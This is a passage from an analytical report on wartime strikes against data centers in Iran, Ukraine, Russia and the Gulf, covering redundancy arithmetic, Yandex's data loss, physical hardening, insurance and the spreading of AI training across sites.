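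Later accounts describe the "digital security center" as a data center. w.media attributes that description to media reports, and CSIS refers more cautiously to a data center "linked to" the bank. Both terms may describe the same building, but a security center could also be an office where staff monitor computers elsewhere. It is also unclear who fired the missile. NDTV writes that it apparently came from US or Israeli forces, whereas Goldman attributes an attack on an Iranian data center to the United States.

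The strike's effect is also uncertain. CSIS says that it disrupted salary payments to the military. But Iran International reported within hours of the strike that online banking at Sepah was down "for a second day", so the outage must have begun before the missile hit. Bank Melli, another large bank, had the same problem, although the report mentions no strike on it. A cyberattack or a wider network failure could have caused the first day's outage, and the missile may have made it worse. Without a statement from the bank, outsiders cannot tell how much of the disruption the missile caused.

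Several articles say that US and Israeli forces hit at least two data centers in Tehran. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, attributes the figure to civil society reports and adds that one of the sites was reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards. Pulse's *The Iran War Is Bringing a New Target Into Focus* attributes it to a nonprofit called Holistic Resilience. The figure may therefore come from a single organization. If the Bank Sepah building is one of its two sites, very little is publicly known about the other.

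## Whether spare sites keep services running: Kyiv and Yandex

Amazon designed its Gulf regions to survive the loss of one zone, but it lost two in the Emirates. A company with more sites should be able to lose more of them before its services stop. Russian attacks on Kyiv in September 2026 and Ukrainian attacks on Yandex in October tested this. Whether services kept running depended largely on how much spare capacity the operators had and where they and their customers kept copies of their data.

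### How much spare capacity is enough

Suppose a company has *n* sites of equal size and wants all its work to continue after it loses *k* of them. The surviving sites then have to carry everything, which limits how full the company can run its sites beforehand:

highest safe load = (*n* − *k*) ÷ *n*

With six sites, the company can use up to 83 percent (five-sixths) of its total capacity and still handle all the work after losing one. To survive the loss of three, it can use only 50 percent, which means paying for two servers for every one its customers need. A company that expects only fires and power cuts will therefore normally plan for one loss. If it runs at 83 percent and loses three sites, the other three can handle only 60 percent of the work.

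Copying data to another site and keeping spare servers there are separate protections. If a pharmacy chain loses its main site and has a full copy of its records at a second site but no free servers there, it cannot use the records until it finds machines to run its software. If it has free servers but no second copy, it can restart its software quickly, but without its records. Maxim Gorshenin told a Russian business radio station that keeping 10 percent of computing capacity in reserve does not guarantee that data will survive, according to BFM.ru's *«Яндекс» не сможет восстановить почти 3% клиентских данных после атак на ЦОДы* (2026). For a company with six equal sites, a 10 percent reserve would not cover the work of one.

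Keeping a second copy at another site makes data loss less likely. If three of six sites burn down, data kept at one randomly chosen site has a 50 percent chance of being lost. Data kept at two randomly chosen sites is lost only if both burn, which has a 20 percent chance (3/6 × 2/5).

| Sites destroyed, out of six | Highest load that still fits | Chance of losing data kept at one site | Chance of losing data kept at two sites |
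|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 20% |

The table assumes that a strike destroys everything in a building, which is usually too pessimistic. It can be too optimistic in assuming that nothing else connects the sites or their supplies. Data Center Dynamics' *Yandex data center experienced major outage caused by support substation* describes an earlier accident at a site with two power lines, either of which could have supplied it. Both came from the same substation, and trouble there caused a major outage.

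### Kyiv

Ukraine's prime minister, Serhiy Koretskyi, said Russian attacks damaged about ten data centers in Kyiv in September, Pervak reports in *У Києві у вересні через атаки РФ були пошкоджені близько 10 дата-центрів*. He said Russia was hitting digital infrastructure as systematically as it hits the power system.

On September 25, Russian forces hit an office building that housed a data center of the telecom company Datagroup. The strike damaged the data center, but Datagroup said all its services continued to run from backup sites. The next day, a strike hit a Cosmonova data center in another office building. Cosmonova had to shut the data center down, which took several television channels off the air, Meduza reported.

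Datagroup's experience shows that a company can lose the use of a building and keep its services running if it has somewhere else to run them. The comparison with Cosmonova is less clear, because the second strike may have done more damage and the account of Datagroup's success comes from the company itself. Television is also harder to move than stored files, because a backup site has to receive each channel's live signal and already be connected to the networks that distribute it.

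### Three strikes on Yandex

Yandex had far more backup capacity than a single company in a Kyiv office block. It runs search, email, maps, taxis and payments for much of Russia, and Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers by mid-2026. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* counts six major Yandex data centers. Citing BBC News Russian, it reports that Yandex regularly held drills, shutting down one of the six and moving its load to the others.

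Ukrainian drones hit three of the six data centers in four days. On October 8 they struck the one at Sasovo, in the Ryazan region, and it shut down completely. On October 9 they struck the Kaluga site and disabled several of its modules. On October 11 they struck a data center near Vladimir, which also shut down completely. The other three were a second site in the Vladimir region and two near Moscow, in Mytishchi and Ivanteyevka.

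Yandex had practiced for the loss of one site, but the first strike still caused widespread outages. A drill is easier than an attack because engineers choose the time and can move workloads before they switch anything off. Such drills also do little for cloud customers who rent servers in only one zone. After the first two strikes, Yandex agreed with three rival cloud companies, VK Cloud, Selectel and K2Cloud, to move affected customers to them faster, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

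After the third strike, Yandex Cloud switched to emergency mode. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at Mobile Research Group, took this to mean that the company had "run out of spare capacity". That is plausible. If the six sites had equal capacity, losing Sasovo, Vladimir and part of Kaluga left between 50 and 67 percent of the original total. A company prepared to lose one site could have been using up to 83 percent of that total, which is more than remained.

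Yandex's sites differ in size. Kaluga is the largest, with 63 megawatts and 3,800 racks, according to Antipov in *Дата-центр «Яндекса» в Калуге*. A newer site in the Vladimir region has about 40 megawatts and 2,800 racks. Part of Kaluga survived, but losing all of it would have removed over one and a half times as much power capacity as losing the newer Vladimir site.

Yandex had also placed some spare capacity very close to the capacity it was meant to back up. In *Infrastructure updates*, Yandex Cloud announced that its new Vladimir zone would be near an existing data center, with a delay of less than one millisecond between them. A product digest from Yandex Cloud (2026) recommends the pair for synchronous replication, which depends on short distances. Being so close makes the sites more vulnerable to drones, which can reach both. Only one of the two had been hit by October 12, but that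 was luck, and a customer with a copy in each was not well protected.

### Services recovered before the equipment

On October 12 the cloud was still in emergency mode. Yandex had said in its last detailed update, the day before, that only part of its rented computing capacity was available and that some customers' databases still had problems. The company was also restricting requests for additional capacity, and even a customer with a good backup needs a machine on which to restore it. Yandex advised customers to rent servers and store backups with its rivals.

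The consumer services came back sooner. Ride bookings and deliveries had resumed by October 19, according to EconoTimes' *Yandex Says 2.84% of Yandex Cloud Customer Data Is Unrecoverable* (2026). By October 29, 18 days after the third strike, Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services, as Vedomosti reported in *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026).

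Replacing the equipment will take much longer. An IT industry source told the Russian business daily Kommersant that deliveries could take up to six months, according to The Insider. Yandex would have to buy through several channels, including some abroad, to get its equipment sooner. Other market participants told the newspaper that it would be nearly impossible to obtain large numbers of servers before the end of 2026. Yandex gave no date, so the six months are an outsider's estimate, made within days of the attacks. Installing and testing the new machines could take additional time.

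In late October, Yandex was making up the shortfall by spreading the work of Yandex Disk, its file storage service, across other companies' sites, and it was returning files gradually, according to Agency Moskva's *Восстановлен доступ к 96% хранящихся на «Яндекс Диске» данных*. The most important spare capacity at that stage may therefore have been outside Yandex.

Russia has 4.2 gigawatts of data center capacity, according to its grid operator, but a large share of it could not serve as backup because it belongs to cryptocurrency miners, whose facilities cannot host banks or government services. Rival cloud providers' data centers were also within reach of Ukrainian drones. ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026) links to its own report of a later drone attack on a data center in the Leningrad region belonging to VK, the company behind VK Cloud.

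All three of Yandex's supercomputers, with a combined capacity of about 50 petaflops (50 million billion calculations a second), were at the data centers Ukraine attacked. ServerNews reports that they were unharmed, and by October 26 Yandex had moved them to a new location. They were out of use only because the whole building had shut down, so Yandex could restore that capacity by trucking them elsewhere instead of waiting for replacements.

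### The data that did not come back

On November 10, Yandex announced that it had restored access to 97.16 percent of customer data in Yandex Cloud and that the other 2.84 percent was permanently lost. It attributed the loss to critical equipment damage and the lack of backups on its platform. Customers who had used the company's backup tools lost no data, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026).

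EconoTimes points out that Yandex did not say how much data it had lost, how many customers were affected or how it had calculated the figures. Reports also differ on what the 2.84 percent is a share of. Meduza treated it as a share of everything in Yandex Cloud and used the company's report for 2025 to estimate the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes and tens of millions of files. The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) describes it as a share of the data affected by the strikes, which would make the total loss smaller.

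On either reading, the loss was far below the table's prediction for customers without second copies. If two of six equal sites had burned out completely, those customers would have lost about a third of their data. Either much of the storage equipment survived, as the supercomputers did, or most of the data had copies elsewhere. Yandex has not published enough to show which mattered more.

Customers without backups had taken a risk, but Yandex had made that easy because, before the attacks, they had to turn on the backup service themselves. The service now starts automatically when a customer creates a new virtual server, unless the customer opts out. This change may not help owners of older virtual servers who never turned backups on.

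Yandex says it is also distributing its cloud computing capacity among new, separate sites in several Russian regions and will keep adding to them, though it has set no target or timetable. It has not disclosed their locations, and Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* calls them "secret availability zones".

Adding sites can help even if total capacity stays the same. A company with 12 equal sites can lose three and keep 75 percent of its capacity, compared with 50 percent if it has six. An attacker would need to hit six of the 12 sites to cut capacity by half. Keeping the new sites secret makes that harder still, provided they do not look like data centers.

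Yandex Disk seems to have fared better than the cloud. Kommersant's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске» после атак на дата-центры* (2026) reports that users could reach 96 percent of their Disk data by October 28 and 99.55 percent by November 19, when the company said that files that would not open were not necessarily lost. On December 2, Alexander Zinchenko, technical director of the Yandex division that runs Disk, told a company conference that the service had lost no data. He put the share of accessible files at 99.9 percent, according to Chikalo (2026), in *Яндекс Диск сохранил все данные в результате сбоя*.

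Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) gives 99.99 percent for the same day. The earlier figure would mean ten times as many inaccessible files as this one. As long as some files remain inaccessible, outsiders cannot verify the company's claim that none are lost.

If Zinchenko is right, the same attacks destroyed some cloud customers' data but no Disk files, even though the buildings may have been equally vulnerable. A likely reason is that Yandex runs Disk itself and can store every file at more than one site, whereas cloud customers chose whether to pay for a backup.

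### Sberbank and the finance ministry

Ukraine attacked other Russian operators later in October. Drones hit a data center in Balakovo belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, but ServerNews reported that all systems were working normally. In Vesti.ru's *Эксперт рассказал, благодаря чему "Яндекс" смог оперативно восстановить данные*, Oraz Durdyev, who heads an association of digital platforms, credited Sberbank's and Yandex's quick recovery to synchronized copies on servers in different places. That fits what is known about Disk. But Durdyev represents the industry, Vesti is a state outlet, and the interview appeared on October 18, more than three weeks before Yandex admitted that some data was permanently lost. Sberbank's systems may also have kept working because the drones did little damage in Balakovo.

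The Russian finance ministry's data center in Gorodets, about 370 kilometers east of Moscow, reportedly holds the tax service's database and several state registers. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center* raises the possibility that the government has lost its taxpayer records. It also cites a Russian media report that Gorodets is one of two main tax-service data centers that operate together from different places, which is a reason to doubt that the records are gone.

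If both sites hold a full copy of the records, the records survive as long as one building does. Keeping the service running is harder, because each site must be able to do all the work alone, so neither can safely run above 50 percent of its capacity. Once one site is out of action, the other has no backup until engineers repair the first. If the two sites divide the data between them, losing one may destroy some of it. It is unclear from the report which arrangement the tax service uses.

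The attack on Gorodets also shows that distance gives little protection within western Russia. The drones reached the town even though it is more than 970 kilometers from the front line. An operator who wants a copy beyond their range has to keep it much farther east or outside the country.

### Why Ukraine had less to lose

Ukraine had already moved its most important data abroad in the first months of the full-scale invasion in 2022, when its government transferred core systems to American cloud providers in an emergency operation. Its largest bank reportedly did the same. The Digital Economic Security Lab (DIESL), a research group led by Vili Lehdonvirta of Aalto University and Oxford, describes the move in *Data centre warfare* (2026) and concludes that Russia is probably more vulnerable than Ukraine to this kind of attack.

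Moving systems abroad solves both parts of the redundancy problem. Russia could not bomb the copies without attacking another state, and spare capacity is not much of a constraint because a government's systems are a small load for a global cloud company. But Ukraine needs allies it can trust to keep the service running, and its ministries need working internet connections to reach the copies. Russian strikes on telecom sites and local data centers can therefore still disrupt services, as the television outages in Kyiv showed.

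Russian companies have fewer options for running services from abroad. The law requires them to store Russians' personal data on servers inside Russia, and sanctions have made foreign services hard to use. DIESL argues that these policies gave Yandex and a few other companies a captive market, which concentrated the country's computing in a small number of large buildings. Yandex has had servers in Kazakhstan since 2024, and VK Cloud has two zones there, but under the storage law those sites cannot simply replace Russian ones.

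DIESL also tried to measure how many organizations depend on Yandex, using records from the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory, which lists the servers that handle email for each web domain. By this measure, about 5 percent of the Russian public-sector domains in the sample rely directly on Yandex for email or for delivering web content. In 2025 the share of public-sector domains using Yandex for email was higher in Tajikistan, at roughly 11 percent, and Kazakhstan, at 7 percent. Among private-sector domains it was about 6.5 percent in Belarus and 5 percent in Uzbekistan. Yandex use appears to have risen in Russia since 2022 and fallen in every other country the group tracked.

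These records reliably indicate who handles an agency's email, but not where it keeps its databases. An agency can run its mail elsewhere and still rent servers from Yandex, or buy a service from a contractor that does. DIESL acknowledges that intermediaries may hide some dependencies. Two federal systems, which track veterinary checks and pesticides, went into emergency mode after the Vladimir strike, and the agency responsible blamed a power outage in the region. If the systems ran in a data center there, a count of email records could easily have missed them.

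The 5 percent figure also concerns only Yandex. DIESL infers that most of the Russian state's critical systems run elsewhere, perhaps in government facilities, with state-linked companies or abroad. It says it does not know how far they rely on Chinese cloud services. A ministry that runs its own data center in Russia avoids Yandex's outages, but its building may still be within range of Ukrainian drones, as the one in Gorodets was.

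## Hardening and defending a data center

Operators can make data centers within range of enemy drones harder to damage, but most data centers start with little such protection. Their guards, fences, cameras and alarms are meant to keep out intruders, not missiles, as Chan notes in *Iran's revenge* (2026). Even ordinary security is expensive. Forbes estimates that 250 gigawatts of new data centers could bring security firms up to $150 billion, excluding drone defense. That is at most $600,000 per megawatt, or about 5 percent of the $12 million per megawatt that Forbes gives for land, power and construction.

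### Stronger walls and separate halls

Reinforced concrete protects against fragments, falling debris and the blast of a near miss. On Data Center Map, the Israeli operator NED advertises a reinforced site with 18 megawatts of power for computing and another 9 planned. NED says it built the site to withstand a direct hit by a small missile and a near miss by a medium or heavy one, but does not claim that it would withstand a direct hit by a heavy missile. The site is also supposed to run for 72 hours without outside supplies.

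Thicker walls do little to protect the outdoor chillers, which the servers need to run. A shield around a chiller has to let large volumes of air through.

Separating the data halls and their utilities limits how much one hit can destroy. Ordinary designs include spares, typically one more cooling unit than the site needs and two complete power systems. These protect against breakdowns, but a fire can destroy a spare chiller along with the one beside it. Narendra Sen, who runs the data center company RackBank, says in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Digital Infrastructure is Now a Strategic Asset in Modern Conflict* that designers must now also plan for threats from the air and interrupted fuel supplies. Moving the spares farther away takes more land, pipes and cable, and it doesn't make a hit less likely.

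Smaller halls also reduce the loss from a single hit. At Lefdal, a data center in a former Norwegian mine, each hall is a separate structure of 10 to 15 megawatts. By contrast, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists buildings of about 100 megawatts each at the AI campus under construction in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI is expected to use. But Lefdal's halls share power, cooling and network equipment, so damage to that equipment could still stop several halls at once.

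### Going underground

Deep rock can protect servers from weapons that would go through a concrete roof. Oracle opened a cloud site in Jerusalem in 2021, nine floors below a technology park. Its Israel manager, Eran Feigenbaum, said services would keep running after a direct missile hit and customers would not notice, according to Israel Hayom's *Underground, but in the cloud* (2021). In Data Center Dynamics' *Techtonic planning 16MW underground data center in Bet Shemesh, Israel*, another company makes a similar promise about a planned site.

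Norway's underground data centers mostly reuse old tunnels. At Rennesøy, the operator Green Mountain converted a NATO ammunition store inside a mountain (DLA Piper, *Military to Market*, 2026). The Lefdal data center is much larger. BeBeez's *Data mining* (2025) reports 80 megawatts in use there, but 3i Infrastructure, which agreed in 2026 to buy a majority stake, lists 37 megawatts in operation and 43 under construction. The higher figure is probably the total capacity customers have ordered.

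| Site | Position | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, Jerusalem | About 50 m underground | No published figure |
| Techtonic, Beit Shemesh (planned) | Underground, depth not stated | 16 MW |
| Lefdal, Norway | 60 m below sea level, 700 m inside a mountain | 37 MW operating, 43 MW under construction |
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | On the surface | 200 MW |
| Stargate UAE, full first phase | On the surface | 1,000 MW |

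The first two Stargate buildings need more than five times the power Lefdal now supplies, and the full one-gigawatt site would need 27 times as much. Lefdal's expansion plans add up to 400 megawatts, so a big mine could in principle hold an AI campus of several hundred megawatts, though Lefdal has not yet operated at anything like that scale.

The cost of building a data center underground depends mostly on whether the cavern already exists. In Fierce Network's *Data centers are ugly why not bury them all*, operators say they can build a cheap shell inside a mine in about 90 days, whereas a building above ground probably costs $600 a square foot or more. Excavating a new cavern adds cost and risk. The law firm White & Case calls underground construction expensive and notoriously unpredictable, and says contractors will accept only limited risk.

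A shallow underground data center may cost no more than an ordinary one above ground. The Israeli company MedOne is spending about $270 million on two data centers that occupy three underground floors, according to Data Center Dynamics' *MedOne to build two underground data centers in Israel*. That comes to about $840 a square foot, within the $600 to $1,100 that MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives for data centers generally. The comparison is rough because the two figures may not cover the same equipment. Three basement floors also give less protection than 50 meters of rock.

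According to TechTarget's *Benefits and challenges of underground data centers*, underground sites are also hard to expand unless the builders planned for it, and having few entrances slows both maintenance and escape. Lefdal has a single way in and out, according to Capacity's *Data Centre of the Month*.

### The heat still has to get out

A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so one that draws 200 megawatts has to remove about 200 megawatts of heat continuously, even if its servers are deep underground. The surrounding rock conducts heat too slowly to absorb that much for long, so the operator has to carry the heat to the air, a river or the sea.

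For a site cooled by seawater, the flow it needs is:

flow = heat ÷ (heat that a cubic meter of water absorbs per degree × temperature rise)

Seawater absorbs about 4.1 megajoules per cubic meter per degree. If the water may warm by 10°C:

200 MW ÷ (4.1 MJ × 10) ≈ 4.9 cubic meters per second

The data centers at Lefdal and Rennesøy are inside mountains but rely on the sea outside for cooling, and large sites usually rely on an outside power line as well. Lefdal takes cold water from the adjacent fjord and has 12 heat exchangers with a total capacity of 90 megawatts. Rennesøy draws seawater from a depth of 100 meters. Lefdal placed new transformers in separate halls deep in the rock, partly to keep drones away from them, according to Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW*. But Lefdal's electricity still comes from a regional grid above ground.

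Burying a data center protects the machines and data better than it protects the service. If an underground site loses its cooling, it has to shut down, but the servers survive and can restart once engineers restore the water supply.

Buried data centers are harder to cool in a desert location such as Abu Dhabi. A campus there would need large chillers on the surface or a long pipeline for seawater, which is much warmer than the water in Norway's fjords.

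### Drones, interceptors and heavier weapons

A site owner can detect drones but has little freedom to stop them in peacetime. Uptime Institute's *Drones over data centers* (2026) says aviation law severely limits how operators can respond. Active defense therefore falls largely to governments. Kahn reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, has said companies expanding in the Middle East may need missile defense at their data centers.

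Interceptors can cost far more than the drones they shoot down, which favors the attacker, but far less than the damage they prevent. By common estimates, a Shahed-type drone, the kind Iran and Russia use, costs $20,000 to $50,000, and a Patriot PAC-3 interceptor costs about $4 million, as much as 80 to 200 drones. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the first two Stargate buildings at $7.6 billion. A hit that destroyed 1 percent of that value would cost $76 million, about as much as 19 interceptors.

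For a site this valuable, the supply of interceptors matters more than their price, because a government at war also needs them for air bases, cities and desalination plants. Guns and small interceptor drones are far cheaper per shot, but they have short ranges, so each site would need its own.

No air defense stops everything. The Emirates had Patriot batteries and the longer-range THAAD system before the war, and Iranian drones still hit two Amazon sites. If a defense has an independent 95 percent chance of stopping each drone, its chance of stopping all 20 in an attack is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Debris can also do damage. According to Hoffman (2026), in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*, wreckage from an Iranian missile set fire to a luxury hotel in Dubai. Reinforced roofs are therefore useful even where air defenses are good.

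The protection a deep hall offers depends on who is attacking. A Shahed drone carries a warhead of roughly 50 kilograms and cannot reach a hall 50 meters down. The United States has a bomb of about 13,600 kilograms designed for buried targets, with a published reach of about 60 meters underground. It used the bomb on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Very few states have anything comparable. An underground site in the Emirates could therefore be well protected against Iranian drones, while a site at the same depth in Iran would be less safe from the United States.

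### Comparing the cost with the value protected

Published cost figures can be used to estimate roughly how much protection is worth buying. The World Economic Forum (2026) cites an average of $11.7 million per megawatt for building data centers in the United States, ranging from $9.3 million to $15 million. Epoch AI estimates the cost of Stargate UAE at $37.9 billion for 1,000 megawatts, or $37.9 million per megawatt. This is so much higher that it almost certainly includes the chips.

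Protection pays for itself in avoided damage if:

chance of total loss that it prevents > extra cost ÷ value of the site

The table assumes that US building costs apply in Abu Dhabi, that an unprotected site would lose everything in a successful attack, and that a protected one would lose nothing. It excludes lost business and harm to users.

| Increase in building cost | Extra cost per megawatt | Chance of total loss it must prevent |
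|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.6 million | 1.5% |
| 25% | $2.9 million | 8% |
| 100% | $11.7 million | 31% |

This chance covers the whole period in which the site keeps that value, which may be only a few years because chips lose value quickly. Modest reinforcement is easy to justify in a country that expects attacks. Doubling the cost of the building makes sense only where a devastating strike is quite likely, or where the loss would go far beyond the equipment, as it could with a military database or a country's only copy of its tax records. The calculation is different for an existing mine, which may add almost no cost.

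### Insurance after the Gulf strikes

Ordinary commercial insurance excludes armed conflict, so developers buy separate war cover. Hoffman quotes Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon, who said in April that the annual price of $100 million of cover had risen from $250,000 before the war to $5 million, or 5 percent of the insured sum. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, that rate corresponds to one total loss every 20 years.

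At that rate, insuring $7.6 billion of buildings and chips would cost $380 million a year. Doubling the cost of the buildings would add about $2.3 billion, or about six years of premiums. But according to Peiser, the most cover developers could buy for one property had fallen from $3 billion to about $100 million, or 1.3 percent of the value of the first two Stargate buildings and their chips. These were wartime prices, and they may have changed since April.

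It may also be unclear whether a policy covers a particular loss. The law firm McGuireWoods' *A New Risk Landscape for AI Infrastructure* (2026) advises policyholders to check war exclusions for gaps and expects insurers to contest complicated claims. If a drone starts a fire and the firefighters' water ruins the servers, the insurer and the policyholder could well disagree about what caused the loss.

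### The changed plan in the Emirates

The Emirates are rethinking their largest AI project because of the war. The plan announced in 2025 was for a single 26-square-kilometer campus in Abu Dhabi with an eventual capacity of 5 gigawatts. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a September Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says the project will now probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering putting some halls underground and the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign also includes interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling.

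The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, was to go ahead at the original site with some added protection. Iran had already threatened it in April, in a video that mapped its location near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops. Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts, are complete. The most ambitious protections would therefore apply mainly to sites the Emirates have yet to build.

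Reuters relied on anonymous sources and could not establish how close the new plan was to approval or what it would cost. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

OpenAI's commitment is less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the company had not signed a lease and that the deal appeared to be on hold, according to *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026), an article from the Russian state-owned news agency ПРАЙМ. OpenAI did not answer the newspaper's questions, but days earlier it had told Reuters that it was making "good progress" on infrastructure in the Emirates. Both accounts can be true, since construction can continue while OpenAI waits to sign a lease.

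### Public protection, or building elsewhere

Some analysts want governments to take more responsibility for protecting data centers. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, March 2026) calls on governments to treat data centers as critical infrastructure and to prioritize spreading them out. According to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*, witnesses told a US House subcommittee that the federal government should do more to prevent attacks. Critical infrastructure status could help a site get police protection, intelligence warnings or priority for fuel, but it would not increase the supply of interceptors. Taxpayers would also have reason to ask why they should pay to defend a private company's chips.

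Others doubt that companies should build such sites in dangerous places. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the Gulf to remain risky after the war and reports that Iran's security chief threatened data centers and undersea cables again in October. Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame advised customers in March to move their computing out of the Middle East. Pure Data Centre Group, a London developer with a damaged site, paused its investment in the region, according to a CNBC report reproduced in reallyducksoup's *Drone Strikes on Data Centers Spook Big Tech, Halting Middle East Projects* (2026).

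Speakers at a forum in June said major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf, Combs reports in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (2026). That prediction is about investment and is weak evidence of safety, but companies do have reasons to stay, notably cheap energy and plentiful land. Governments also have reasons to want data centers at home. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency to advanced AI models. When Oracle opened its Jerusalem site, Israel's communications minister welcomed the chance to keep the country's information inside Israel.

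Model training can run almost anywhere, so locating it somewhere safer is usually better than paying extra for a bunker. Hardening makes more sense for records and services that a government insists on keeping within its borders. These often need only a few megawatts, which existing underground sites already handle.

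## Dispersing and rebuilding AI computing

A developer that cannot defend one campus well enough can spread its computing over several. Finished models are easy to run this way. Training is harder to spread because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but since 2025 several companies have trained large models across distant sites. If an attacker destroys a site, the length of the delay depends on how quickly the owner can replace the building, the power equipment and above all the chips.

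### Why training stays in one place

During training, each chip works on a share of the text and calculates how the model's parameters (its internal numbers) should change. The chips then combine these updates, apply them, and begin the next step with identical parameters. Mark Russinovich explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that if any part of this process is slow, the other chips sit idle until it finishes.

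A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers also have to divide the model itself. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe how wiring limits the ways to divide it, since chips in one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second but servers exchange only tens of gigabytes per second with each other. Engineers therefore keep the heaviest traffic, which comes from splitting single calculations between chips, inside a server. Updates are combined only once per step, so that exchange is best suited to long distances.

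Even that exchange is large. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and the chips send each update as a 16-bit number. One full set is then 16 trillion bits:

transfer time = 16 trillion bits ÷ link speed

The last column of the table assumes that the chips calculate for 5 seconds between exchanges and wait during the transfer. Five seconds is roughly the figure for a very large run in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

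| Link | Speed (bits per second) | Time to send one set | Time chips spend calculating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home internet upload | 60 million | 3.1 days | 0.002% |
| Business internet connection | 10 billion | 27 minutes | 0.3% |
| Fast port on an AI server | 400 billion | 40 seconds | 11% |
| Microsoft's private AI network | 400 trillion | 0.04 seconds | 99% |

The Microsoft figure comes from company executive Scott Guthrie, quoted in *multicluster training*. It describes the company's whole network, so the capacity between two particular sites may be lower. Distance matters much less than capacity, since a signal in fiber takes only about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers.

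### Communicating less often

Developers without such a network can make their sites exchange updates less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone for a set number of steps. It then sends the total change in its parameters, and the system averages the changes from all *M* sites:

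average change = (change at site 1 + … + change at site *M*) ÷ *M*

A second calculation applies this average to the shared model, taking earlier rounds into account, and all sites start the next round from the result. The original experiments used up to 500 steps per round with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025)

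In the example above, 500 steps take 2,500 seconds. Sending the changes over the business connection takes 1,600 seconds, so the chips calculate 61 percent of the time instead of 0.3 percent. Rounding each number to 4 bits cuts the transfer to 400 seconds and raises the share to 86 percent. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, also sends the model in pieces while the chips keep calculating, which removes most of the remaining wait. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a related method for models with more than 100 billion parameters.

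In both DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo, every site has to wait for the slowest one. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Once some groups of chips have sent updates, a central program waits briefly for the others, then merges the updates it has received. It gives missing groups no weight, and the remaining groups train without interruption.

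Splitting AI chips into independent groups was designed to handle breakdowns, but it would work the same way if a missile destroyed a campus. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, an ordinary system that could keep running with fewer chips spent 58 percent of its computing time on useful work. Splitting the chips into four groups raised this to 82 percent, and eight groups raised it to 88 percent. However, the failed chips in the simulation returned to service after a while, and bombed chips would not.

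Training in separate groups can make the model worse. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Douillard and colleagues found no clear loss of quality with eight groups, in models of up to 9 billion parameters. They also found that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, though frontier models are far larger than any they tested.

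Short interruptions to the links between sites seem to do little harm to training. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated four sites and found that missing 2 percent of the exchanges between them made no clear difference to the model's final error. When long outages made sites miss about a quarter of the exchanges, the error rose by roughly 16 percent. The model had only 22,000 parameters, so these figures may not carry over to large models. If they do, an attacker who cut a cable for an hour would do little to disrupt training.

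### Training across several campuses

A rich company can avoid most of these compromises by laying its own fiber. Epoch AI worked out a plan for a 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of cable. Each exchange would take about 0.22 seconds, so training would take at most 5 percent longer than on a single campus. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

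Companies already do this on a smaller scale. In 2025 Nvidia split the training of a 340-billion-parameter model between data centers in Chicago and Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers apart, and kept over 96 percent of the single-site speed. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they can work on one training job. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 at several sites, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), but has not published the model's size. The largest multi-site runs may well be commercial ones of undisclosed size.

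Smaller groups have trained models over the ordinary internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which up to 20 participants at a time each contributed at least eight high-end GPUs. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) reports a test with 48 single GPUs in five American data centers. Google DeepMind (2026) used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a model in four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

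| Run | Parameters | Where it ran | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (2025) | 340 billion | 2 data centers | Over 96% of single-site speed |
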